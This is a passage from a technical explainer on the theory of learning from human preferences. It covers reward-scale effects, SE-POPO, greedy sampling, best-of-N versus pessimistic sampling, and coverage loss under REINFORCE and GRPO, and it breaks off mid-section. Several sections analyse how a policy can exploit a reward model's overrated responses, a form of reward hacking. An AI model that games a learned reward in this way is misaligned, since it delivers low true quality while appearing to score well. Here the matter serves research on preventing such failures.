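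Choices depend only on differences in reward, so we can't use them to detect a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, but such shifts cause no regret. The scale of the rewards matters because it determines how consistently people choose. If the delivery robot's rewards were on the Bradley–Terry scale, people would prefer the footpath (0.8) to the ditch (0) only 69% of the time. If they actually prefer it 99.99% of the time, the two rewards must be 9.2 apart. We therefore can't rescale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, as we did in earlier sections.

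### Why large differences are hard to measure

The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z$ is the difference in reward between two responses. The slope is 0.25 at $z=0$ and about 0.000045 at $z=10$. A response whose reward is 10 higher than another's wins 99.995% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 12 higher wins 99.999%. Raising the difference from 10 to 12 changes the probability of winning by less than 0.00004.

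The variance of a single choice is also $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so $m$ comparisons of the same two responses measure their reward difference with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{m\,\sigma'(z)}$. A standard error of 0.5 takes 16 comparisons when the responses are about equally good. When their rewards differ by 10, the same standard error takes about 88,000 comparisons, and the worse response wins only about four of them. If the worse response never wins, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite. Theorems about learning from comparisons therefore usually assume that rewards lie in a bounded range.

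### From preference error to reward error

Suppose that, for each prompt, the true rewards lie within a range of $R_{\max}$, and so do the learned ones. Every reward difference is then between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and the slope is never below $\sigma'(R_{\max})$. By the mean value theorem, an error in a predicted probability can hide an error in the reward difference that is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(R_{\max})}=e^{R_{\max}}+2+e^{-R_{\max}}$$

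times as large. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pref}}$ be the root-mean-square error of the predicted probabilities when both responses are independent draws from the data. The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. So, after subtracting the average error for each prompt, which has no effect on regret, the root-mean-square reward error satisfies

$$\varepsilon_2\;\le\;\frac{e^{R_{\max}}+2+e^{-R_{\max}}}{\sqrt2}\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pref}}.$$

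The earlier regret bound multiplies $\varepsilon_2$ by a coverage factor, so poor coverage and a wide reward range compound each other.

| Reward range | Chance that the best response beats the worst | Slope at that difference | Largest $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pref}}$ that guarantees a reward error within 1% of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.0028 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.00047 |
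| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.0000064 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.000000002 | 0.0000000006 |

The exponential factor is a real effect. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 12, and the data compare each of them only with a bad response whose reward is 0. A reward model that swaps the two good rewards mispredicts the probability of each choice by less than 0.00004, but a policy that picks the response with the highest predicted reward has a regret of 2.

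Some theorems omit this factor from the rates they state. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves that three training methods approach an ideal language model at a rate of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, but this rate omits constants that depend only on the reward bound. In its version of the Bradley–Terry model, the reward of a response is a fixed multiple of its log-probability under the ideal model. If two responses of 500 tokens differ in probability by a factor of 1.22 per token, their log-probabilities differ by about 100. If the multiple is 0.1, their rewards differ by about 10, so by the slope argument the omitted constant could be in the tens of thousands.

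### Returns that grow with length

When people compare whole trajectories, $R_{\max}$ is the range of returns. In a task with $H$ steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, that range can be as large as $H$, which makes the factor $e^H$. An advantage of 0.1 per step adds up to 10 over 100 steps. People will then almost always choose the better trajectory, so their choices will give very little information about how much better it is.

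Ren and Xie extend their algorithm for learning from totals to comparisons, and the main term of their regret bound is multiplied by $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the preference function over all possible differences in return. They treat the preference model as fixed and conclude that regret still grows as $H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps. But if each unit of reward is also one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, $\alpha$ is about $e^{-H}$. At 20 steps the extra factor is about 22,000, and offsetting it takes 485 million times as many comparisons.

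The exponential does not appear in every long task. If people respond to the average reward per step, the differences they see never exceed 1, however long the task is. The error in the total return is then at most $5.1H$ times the error in the predicted probability. A longer chatbot response also need not have a wider reward range. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes text token by token but assumes that the total reward of a response stays within a fixed range.

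### How SE-POPO chooses comparisons

Comparisons are more informative when the two responses are close in quality. People almost always prefer either of the responses with rewards of 10 and 12 to a bad one, so comparisons with a bad response reveal little about which of the two is better. When the two are compared directly, people prefer the better one 88% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 such comparisons is right 99.9% of the time. A learner that can request new labels may therefore be able to avoid the exponential factor.

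XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, requests new labels but always compares the current policy's response with one from the original model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons instead of training a separate reward model. XPO adds an exploration bonus because, without one, training may never sample a good response that the original model rarely produces. In their example with two possible responses and a KL penalty weight of 0.01, DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best penalized reward for more than 130,000 rounds, even with new labels in every round.

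The bonus does not remove the dependence on the reward range. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, say that all earlier bounds for this kind of learning grow exponentially with $R_{\max}$, and that Xie and colleagues had asked whether this could be avoided. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids it by changing the opponent, the policy that writes the second response:

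1. Start with the original model as the opponent.
2. In each round, draw a prompt, take one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and ask a labeller which is better.
3. Refit the policy to the comparisons so far with the DPO objective, plus a bonus for its predicted chance of beating the opponent.
4. After $T$ rounds, pool the policies from all the rounds into one that picks among them at random. Make this the new opponent and repeat from step 2, for about $R_{\max}$ intervals in total.

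The bonus in step 3 is for a high predicted probability of winning, while XPO's is for a high predicted reward. This lets Chen and colleagues bound the shortfall in win rate without converting it into reward. After $T$ rounds against one opponent, the gap between the policy's win rate and the best policy's is of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the KL penalty, where $d$ is the number of features that determine the preference probabilities.

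*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) states all its guarantees in comparison probabilities. But win rate against a weak opponent is a poor measure of quality, because a response whose reward is 5 higher than the opponent's wins only 0.7 percentage points less often than one whose reward is 10 higher.

SE-POPO therefore needs a way back from win rates to rewards, and a lemma provides one for opponents that are good enough. Let $y^\star$ be the best response, $y$ the policy's response and $y'$ the opponent's. If $y$ is at most 1 better than $y'$, then

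$$r(y^\star)-r(y)\;\le\;20\,R_{\max}\,\big[\Pr(y^\star\succ y')-\Pr(y\succ y')\big].$$

The proof relies on $y$ then beating $y'$ at most 75% of the time. If $y^\star$ beats $y'$ more than 80% of the time, its win rate is at least 0.05 higher than that of $y$, and multiplying this gap by $20R_{\max}$ gives at least the full reward range. The same argument works if $y$ wins less than 45% of the time, because $y^\star$ always wins at least half. In the remaining cases, both reward differences are between −0.5 and 1.5, where the slope is never below 0.149.

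The lemma applies because the opponent changes. Suppose the opponent's response is 10 worse than the best one. The best response would beat it almost every time, so a policy whose win rate is at most five percentage points lower wins at least 95% of the time, which means its response must be at least 2.9 better than the opponent's. Each new opponent is therefore clearly better than the last, until its response is within 1 of the best for nearly all prompts. For those prompts, no response can be more than 1 better than the opponent's, so the lemma applies.

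For a regret of at most $\epsilon$, the theorem requires a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\,\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\mathcal R$ is the reward class. The final regret is proportional to $R_{\max}^3/\sqrt T$. One factor of $R_{\max}$ comes from the lemma, one from errors that accumulate over the intervals, and one from prompts on which the opponent is still bad, where the loss can be the whole range. $T$ must therefore grow as $R_{\max}^6$, and there are about $R_{\max}$ intervals.

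The theorem shows that exponential growth in $R_{\max}$ is avoidable, but it does not show that SE-POPO needs fewer labels at moderate ranges. Ignoring constants, $R_{\max}^7$ is larger than $e^{R_{\max}}$ for every $R_{\max}$ from 2 to 21, and at a range of 21 the worst response beats the best only about once in a billion comparisons. The theorem also assumes that the reward class contains the true reward and that preference probabilities are linear in the $d$ features, although an appendix replaces $d$ with a more general measure of complexity.

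### Experiments with SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for three rounds, with a reward model as the labeller. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with DPO on fresh comparisons.

| Method after three rounds | Win rate, new prompts from the training distribution | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Average response length |
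|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

The labeller used in training also judged the results in the first two columns. SE-POPO came first in all three comparisons, but it led XPO by only 0.3 points on prompts like those in training.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of the changing opponent, because in the experiments all three methods drew both responses from the latest policy and differed only in the bonus. Chen and colleagues also simplified SE-POPO's bonus because computing it in full was too slow, and they chose its weight based on performance on AlpacaEval.

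A separate test did vary the opponent, running DPO once with both responses from the latest policy and once with the second response from the original model. After three rounds, the win rates against the original model were 91.2% and 89.4% respectively. The average rewards were probably −0.02 with the latest policy as the opponent and −2.63 with the original model. The printed table gives these two values the other way round, but in the accompanying text the latest policy is the better opponent, and the main results also give −0.02 for DPO with the latest policy. If the table entries are swapped, the test supports the idea that a policy stops learning much once it beats its opponent nearly every time.

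### Greedy sampling

A later result seems to suggest that such care is unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that fits rewards to the comparisons so far and then adopts the best policy for those rewards, with no exploration bonus. The second response in each comparison comes from the original model. The total regret over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$. When the comparisons are collected in advance, the number needed is proportional to $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

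This bound is also exponential, but in a different parameter, $\eta$, where $1/\eta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. The bound on total regret is proportional to $\eta\,e^{2\eta}$. Because the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the slope of the logistic function is at least 0.197, so converting preferences to rewards adds only a constant factor.

The factor $e^{2\eta}$ comes from coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1, any policy that is optimal for the penalized objective makes each response at most $e^\eta$ times as likely as the original model does, and this ratio enters the bound when the proof moves from one policy to the other. Wu and colleagues also prove a version for general preferences, which may be cyclic, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. That version uses neither rewards nor a logistic function, but its bound is still exponential in $\eta$.

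For a fixed set of comparisons, the required number is

$$\frac{6\,\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $C$ is the worst-case ratio between pairs of responses from the original model and pairs in the data, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With a penalty weight of 0.1, $\eta$ is 10 and the factor $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$ alone is about 79 billion.

Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the dependence on $\eta$ is necessary. In small simulations with six possible responses and $\eta=1$, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than methods with an exploration bonus. Greedy sampling also converged with $\eta=2$ and $\eta=3$.

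The two guarantees also apply to different objectives. Greedy sampling has low regret for reward minus the penalty, whereas SE-POPO's theorem concerns the reward alone. That theorem requires the penalty weight to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$, and with such a small weight the bound for greedy sampling would grow exponentially in $\sqrt T$ and soon become vacuous.

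## What the bounds say about language models

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and writes responses of 1,000 tokens. It can then give

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000}\approx10^{4699}$$

different responses to a single prompt. If the complete response is the action, $d_{\min}$ is at most $10^{-4699}$, and the basic bound is vacuous unless the average reward error $\varepsilon$ is smaller than that. Short responses barely help, since 20 tokens already allow $10^{94}$ texts. The token-by-token description doesn't help either, because its last state-action pair still contains the whole response.

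We could never collect enough data to certify such a small error. If a reward model scores a billion random test responses perfectly, we can be 95% confident only that it makes large mistakes on fewer than about three responses in a billion. To show with the same confidence that this fraction is below $10^{-4699}$, we would need about $3\times10^{4699}$ tests.

The requirement is this severe because the bound allows for a policy that always gives the one response in $10^{4699}$ that the reward model overrates. But a training method that learns from sampled responses would have to sample that response first. Such a method can reach only policies much closer to the base model, so their coverage is a better guide to how accurate the reward model must be than the probability of the rarest text.

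### The reward error for a given policy

Let $d(y)$ be the base model's probability of response $y$ to some prompt, and $\pi(y)$ the probability under another policy. The gap between that policy's learned and true returns satisfies

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\mathbb E_d\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{d(y)}\,|\hat r(y)-r(y)|\right]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_d\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{d(y)}\Big)^{2}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_d\big[(\hat r(y)-r(y))^2\big]}\;=\;\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon_2.$$

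The first step rewrites an average over the policy's responses as a weighted average over the base model's. The second applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the mean of a product by the product of the root-mean-squares. The last step holds because the average of the squared ratio over $d$ equals the average of the ratio itself over $\pi$, which gives $C$.

The result does not include the vocabulary size or the response length. If 1% of the base model's responses are good, the policy that samples from the base model and keeps only the good ones has $C=100$, so the factor is 10. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, its estimate of this policy's average reward is off by at most 0.1. The error reaches 0.1 if the reward model scores every good response 0.1 too low and all the others exactly.

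With many prompts, $C$ is an average over the prompts, and the hard ones dominate it. Suppose 10% of responses are good on half of the prompts and 0.01% are good on the other half. About 5% of all responses are good, but $C$ is the average of 10 and 10,000, which is 5,005, so the factor rises from 10 to 71.

### Why the trained policy needs coverage too

As with the delivery robot, good coverage of the best policy doesn't limit how much the reward model can overrate another policy. Suppose 1% of responses have a true reward of 0.9 and the rest have a true reward of 0. The learned reward is exact, except that one worthless response in a million gets a score of 1. Then $\varepsilon_2=0.001$, and the reward model's error on the policy that gives only good responses is at most 0.01. But the policy with the highest learned reward always gives the flawed response. Its $C$ is a million, the bound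 on its error is $1{,}000\times0.001=1$, and its regret is 0.9.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret by combining the error of the learned reward with a coverage factor. This factor accounts for every policy on a path from the one optimal for the learned reward to the one optimal for the true reward. When rewards are bounded, the error term is too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so its method selects which responses to label to try to keep that factor small. Because the path depends on the unknown true reward, the method is designed for the worst case within a class of possible rewards.

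Best-of-N limits its own coverage coefficient. It can return a response only if that response is among the $N$ draws, which happens with probability at most $N\,d(y)$. So $C\le C_\infty\le N$. In the example with the flawed response, best-of-N improves for a while and then gets worse:

| Draws | Chance of drawing the flawed response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.57 |
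| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.00004 |

### A limit for every method

There is a limit to how well any method can do with the same reward model, even if it avoids the flawed response. Suppose the learned reward is 0.5 for every response, and the base model's responses fall into 100 equally likely groups. The true reward is 0.7 in one unknown group and 0.5 in the others. The root-mean-square error is then $\sqrt{0.01\times0.2^2}=0.02$.

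A policy that gives only responses from the better group has $C=100$ and a return of 0.7. Any method must give at least one of the groups a probability of 1% or less, and the learned reward gives no evidence that this group is the better one. If it is, the method's return is at most 0.502, so its regret is at least 0.198, just under $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_2=0.2$. The reward model overrates no responses in this example, so the regret comes from good responses that it fails to recognise.

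Huang and colleagues prove a general version for methods that can draw responses from a base model, see their probabilities and query a learned reward. For every base model, every such method and every $C$ from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a true reward and a comparison policy with coverage at most $C$ for which the regret is at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_2^2}.$$

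With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.02$, this is 0.05. More computation cannot lower it, because neither the base model nor the reward model contains the missing information.

### Best-of-N compared with the limit

For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{C(\pi^\star)\log(1/\varepsilon_2)}{N}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon_2,$$

once $N$ is larger than a constant times $C(\pi^\star)\log(1/\varepsilon_2)$. The first term falls as more draws make it likelier that the sample contains something as good as the comparison policy's responses. The second term is the bound $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_2$ for best-of-N itself, whose $C$ can be as large as $N$.

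Growth with $\sqrt N$ can occur in the worst case. For any $N$, a reward model can overrate a group of responses by $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon_2$ and still have a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon_2$, if the base model gives responses from that group with probability $1/N$. Best-of-N draws at least one response from the group 63% of the time. The flawed response in the table is an example with $N$ equal to a million.

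The two terms balance when $N$ is about $(C/\varepsilon_2)^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms, which gives a regret of order $C^{1/3}\varepsilon_2^{2/3}$. This is worse than the limit. If $C$ is close to 1 and $\varepsilon_2=0.001$, the regret is about 0.01 instead of 0.001. Choosing $N$ better doesn't help in the worst case, because for every $N$ there is a problem with roughly constant $C$ on which best-of-N has a regret of order $\varepsilon_2^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. With few draws, no method has enough information to match the comparison policy, while with many draws, the reward model's errors affect best-of-N's selection too much.

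Best-of-N does better when the comparison policy's worst-case density ratio $C_\infty$ is small too. The first term then shrinks exponentially, as $e^{-N/C_\infty}$, so $N$ only has to be a little larger than $C_\infty$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{C_\infty}\,\varepsilon_2$, up to a logarithmic factor. This includes every task where an answer is either right or wrong, because $C$ and $C_\infty$ are equal for the policy that keeps only the base model's right answers. When rewards are graded, $C_\infty$ can be exponentially larger than $C$.

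### A method that reaches the limit

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, whose regret matches the limit up to a constant. It uses the policy that maximises the learned reward minus $\beta$ times the $\chi^2$ divergence from the base model:

$$\hat\pi(y)=d(y)\,w(y),\qquad w(y)=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight $w$ is the density ratio. It grows only in proportion to the learned reward, so a slightly higher score cannot attract all of the probability.

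The algorithm samples from this policy without any training:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ for which the weights average 1 over these responses.
3. Draw $N$ more responses and go through them in turn, accepting each with probability $w(y)/M$, where $M=(1-\lambda)/\beta$ is the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted response.

A short calculation shows why the penalty works. Split the regret into three differences, as in the derivation of the basic bound. Write $C^\star$ for the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy and $\hat C$ for that of $\hat\pi$. The reward model misjudges the two policies by at most $\sqrt{C^\star}\,\varepsilon_2$ and $\sqrt{\hat C}\,\varepsilon_2$. The comparison policy's learned return can exceed that of $\hat\pi$ only by as much as its penalty does, which is $\frac\beta2(C^\star-\hat C)$ with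 the factor of one half in their definition of $\chi^2$. So

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{C^\star}\,\varepsilon_2+\frac\beta2C^\star+\Big(\sqrt{\hat C}\,\varepsilon_2-\frac\beta2\hat C\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is at most $\varepsilon_2^2/(2\beta)$ for any $\hat C$, so the bound doesn't depend on the coverage of the trained policy. Choosing $\beta=\varepsilon_2/\sqrt{C^\star}$ gives a regret of at most $2\sqrt{C^\star}\,\varepsilon_2$.

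In the example with the flawed response, this choice makes $\beta=0.0001$ and $\lambda\approx0.89$. The flawed response has a weight of about 1,100, so the policy gives it 0.11% of the time. With best-of-N, that probability approaches 100% as $N$ grows.

Sampling accurately from this policy takes about $\sqrt{C^\star}/\varepsilon_2$ draws, up to logarithmic factors, which is 500 when $C^\star=100$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.02$. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can reach the limit with fewer than about $1/\varepsilon_2$ draws. The ideal $\beta$ depends on two quantities that engineers usually don't know, so they have to tune it. But for a fixed $\beta$, additional draws never take the regret above its guaranteed level, whereas in best-of-N, $N$ controls both computation and caution, so additional draws also make the method less cautious.

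### Experiments with 8,192 draws

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N (BoN) and InferenceTimePessimism (ITP) on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions (from MMLU). They generated about 20,000 responses per question with small open models and scored them with four reward models. The table shows the relative change in accuracy over a single response from the base model Mistral-7B, with $N=8{,}192$.

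| Reward model | GSM8K, BoN | GSM8K, ITP | MATH, BoN | MATH, ITP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B parameters) | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

The standard errors are about 2 points for GSM8K and 7 to 12 points for MATH. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than taking the first response, and the penalty prevented this. With the strongest reward model, the penalty lowered the score on GSM8K by about 10 points. The comparison favours the penalised method, because Huang and colleagues used its best $\beta$ but did not tune $N$ for best-of-N. They report that the two methods perform about equally well when $N$ is tuned too. Their theory predicts this, since all these tasks have right and wrong answers. Their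 small test with open-ended questions was too noisy to show which method was better.

At $N=8{,}192$ the second term of the best-of-N bound is about $90\,\varepsilon_2$, so the bound is vacuous unless $\varepsilon_2$ is below 0.011. Few reward models are likely to be that accurate, yet three of the four greatly improved the accuracy of the answers, so their errors must be much less harmful than the worst case. Huang and colleagues found that on one GSM8K question, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one. On such a question, best-of-N is almost certain to return a right answer once $N$ is large enough, no matter how large $\varepsilon_2$ is.

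### Regret in win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* argues that best-of-N looks suboptimal only because the analysis measures regret in expected reward. The paper instead uses the win rate against the base model and replaces $\varepsilon_2$ with the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, which is roughly how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two base-model responses is better. The regret of best-of-N is then at most of order $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, up to a logarithmic factor, plus a term for the part of the comparison policy that $N$ draws cannot reproduce. With the right $N$, no method can improve on best-of-N's regret by more than a logarithmic factor.

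The result differs because the hard cases for expected reward involve small groups of responses with much higher rewards, and these hardly affect a win rate. If a response already beats 99% of the base model's responses, a far better one can raise the win rate by at most one percentage point. For the same reason, a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in expected reward.

Best-of-N still gets worse in this setting when $N$ is too large. The paper's remedy is to draw $N$ responses and return a random one from the top $1/M$, ranked by learned reward. The density ratio is then at most about $M$, however large $N$ is. In the example with the flawed response and $M=100$, nearly everything in the top 1% is good, and the method returns the flawed response about one time in 10,000.

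### How much coverage base models have

These guarantees are useful only if $C$ is moderate, which depends on how often base models give good responses. For tasks with checkable answers, researchers can measure this by repeated sampling. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in $k$ attempts (pass@k). Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of a sample of 128 MATH problems within 100 attempts and 98.44% within 10,000.

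Coverage was much worse for some other models and tasks. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the programming problems in CodeContests at the first attempt and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts, while the Pythia models solved none. But on MATH, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of its correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, because only the final answer counts.

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, then $C=10{,}000$ for that problem, and keeping the error below 0.1 for a policy that always solves it requires $\varepsilon_2<0.001$. When Brown and colleagues used reward models or a majority vote to pick Llama's final answers on MATH, the largest gain in accuracy between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The right answers were almost always in the sample, but these methods often failed to pick them.

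The same measurements contain information about the average of $C$ over problems. If $p$ is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then $C=1/p$ for the policy that gives only right answers, and $1/p=\sum_{k\ge0}(1-p)^k$. Averaging over problems gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1p\Big]=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\big(1-\text{pass@}k\big).$$

Llama's failure rate on MATH was still 17.1% at 100 attempts and 1.56% at 10,000. Since the rate never rises with more attempts, the average of $C$ is at least about 170. Most of that average comes from the two problems the model never solved.

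Between these two points the failure rate fell roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. If it continued at that rate forever, the sum would be infinite. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) attributes such slow progress to variation in difficulty, with a long tail of problems that the model rarely solves. If the failure rate falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, halving it takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts, or about four times as many at Llama's rate. Any problems that the model cannot solve keep pass@k below 1, however many attempts it makes.

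The length of the tail is hard to estimate without very large samples. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard estimator of pass@k needs at least $k$ attempts per problem, and that fitting a power law to small $k$ can give the wrong slope for large $k$. This is because the failure rate may be a sum of two power laws, and the slower one can dominate only once the faster one has faded. The paper's method instead fits a distribution of difficulty to the number of successes on each problem and makes more attempts on the hard problems. Its predictions came closer than those of earlier methods to results based on 10,000 attempts per problem.

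A few hopeless problems need not ruin the guarantee. Take any comparison policy and remove the responses that it makes at least $N$ times as likely as the base model does. If they make up a fraction $\delta$ of its responses, the rest form a policy with $C\le N/(1-\delta)$ and a return at most $\delta$ lower. The regret of the penalised method against the original policy is then at most

$$\delta+2\sqrt{\frac{N}{1-\delta}}\;\varepsilon_2.$$

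With $N=100$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.01$, this is about 0.26, even if the remaining 5% of responses have an infinite density ratio.

### How next-token prediction produces coverage

The fraction $\delta$, as a function of $N$, is the coverage profile that Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study in *The Coverage Principle*. They prove that for pass-or-fail tasks the profile determines, up to constants, how well best-of-N can do in the worst case when selecting with the true reward. They then ask why a model trained to predict the next token should have a good profile relative to its training text.

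The usual measure of success in such training is cross-entropy, which exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence between the training distribution and the model. It gives a weak guarantee:

$$\delta\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\log(N/e)}.$$

KL adds up over the tokens of a text. If it is 0.01 per token, it is 10 for a text of 1,000 tokens, and the inequality guarantees $\delta\le0.1$ only when $N$ is about $10^{44}$. Chen and colleagues show that KL can grow in proportion to the length of the text even in a simple model with one feature.

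The coverage profile can be good even when KL is infinite. Suppose one text in a thousand has some unusual property, and a training set of 100 texts contains no such text. A model that fits the frequencies in this set gives the property a probability of zero. KL is then infinite, but the model leaves only 0.1% of the texts uncovered.

Chen and colleagues prove that this is typical of maximum likelihood, the criterion behind next-token prediction. If a model makes a training text $N$ times less likely than the true distribution does, the text lowers the model's log-likelihood by $\log N$ relative to the truth. A model that does this to many texts cannot have the highest likelihood. With $n$ training texts, the resulting bound on $\delta$ is

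$$\delta\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\log N}\cdot\frac{\text{fine complexity}}{n}+\frac{\text{coarse complexity}}{n},$$

where the two complexities are logarithms of covering numbers of the model class. The fine one counts models that differ slightly in their log-probabilities, and the coarse one counts only those that differ by about $\log N$. The length of the text does not appear explicitly. It can enter through the complexities, but for a model with a small number of features it does so only logarithmically.

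In a graph-reasoning experiment, KL at the end of training grew linearly with sequence length, while the coverage profile did not change. For large $k$, the coverage profile also predicted pass@k better than KL did.

The theorem has several conditions that matter for a real base model. It assumes that the model class contains the true distribution of the text, although Chen and colleagues have weaker results without this assumption. The training data must also contain good responses. If 10% of the responses are good, a fraction $\delta$ of uncovered text can translate into a failure rate of $10\delta$. The theorem also concerns the exact maximum of the likelihood. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example, can produce a model whose profile gets worse in proportion to length, but rescaling the gradients removes this dependence. Nobody can check the profile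 directly, because the true probability of a text is unknown.

### Losing coverage during training

Best-of-N always samples from the base model, but reinforcement learning samples from a policy that changes. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that this policy can lose the base model's good coverage even while its reward rises. They measure coverage by averaging $1/p$ over prompts, where $p$ is now the probability of an optimal response.

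The theorem is about REINFORCE, the basic method that repeatedly moves the policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. For any target regret $\epsilon$ up to 1/64, there is a task with one prompt and a base model with $1/p\le6$ on which REINFORCE gets stuck. During training, $1/p$ grows to a value exponential in $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, while the reward keeps rising. The gradient then almost vanishes, and the policy needs exponentially many steps to recover. In the same task, 26 draws from the base model would contain an optimal response with 99% probability.

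The theorem assumes exact gradients and the true reward, so its result does not come from sampling noise or reward error. Each step changes a response's score (the logarithm of its probability before normalisation) in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average. A common, fairly good response therefore gains more than a rare, excellent one.

For example, suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, the second-best has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.7, and the only other response has a reward of 0. The average reward is about 0.797. The step raises the best response's score in proportion to $\frac16\times0.203\approx0.034$ and the second-best's in proportion to $0.7\times0.103\approx0.072$. After normalisation, the best response is slightly less likely, even though the average reward has gone up. This decline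 soon reverses in this example, but in the task that Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct, it continues until the optimal response has almost disappeared.

A KL penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent the loss, because it has to be weak enough to let the policy reach the target. Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that resetting the penalty's reference point to the latest policy helps. Each round can then use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. If training solves every round accurately enough, then for most prompts each policy gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did.

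When training collapses in this way, it has not found a policy whose learned return matches the comparison policy's, so the shortfall $\eta$ in the basic bound is large no matter how accurate the reward model is.

Sampling makes rare responses easier to lose. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If 1% of the model's answers to a prompt are right, a group of eight contains no right answer 92% of the time, and the prompt then contributes almost nothing to the update. Meanwhile, updates from easier prompts keep changing the shared parameters.

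Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and compared it with the base model. The trained model did worse mainly on problems that the base model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts but had a fair chance of solving within 256 attempts. For these problems, $C$ lies between 10 and about 500. A modified method kept the policy close to the base model on any prompt for which eight base-model answers were all wrong. Across three training runs, this method did better than ordinary GRPO both with a single attempt and with many.

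## Penalties that keep the policy near its data

Most RLHF training maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty's weight, $\beta$, limits how much more likely training can make any response, however many states or responses there are.

### How a penalty limits the density ratio

Take a one-step task, such as writing a complete response. With a KL penalty, training maximises $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,d)$, where $d$ is the base model's distribution. The best policy reweights the base model exponentially:

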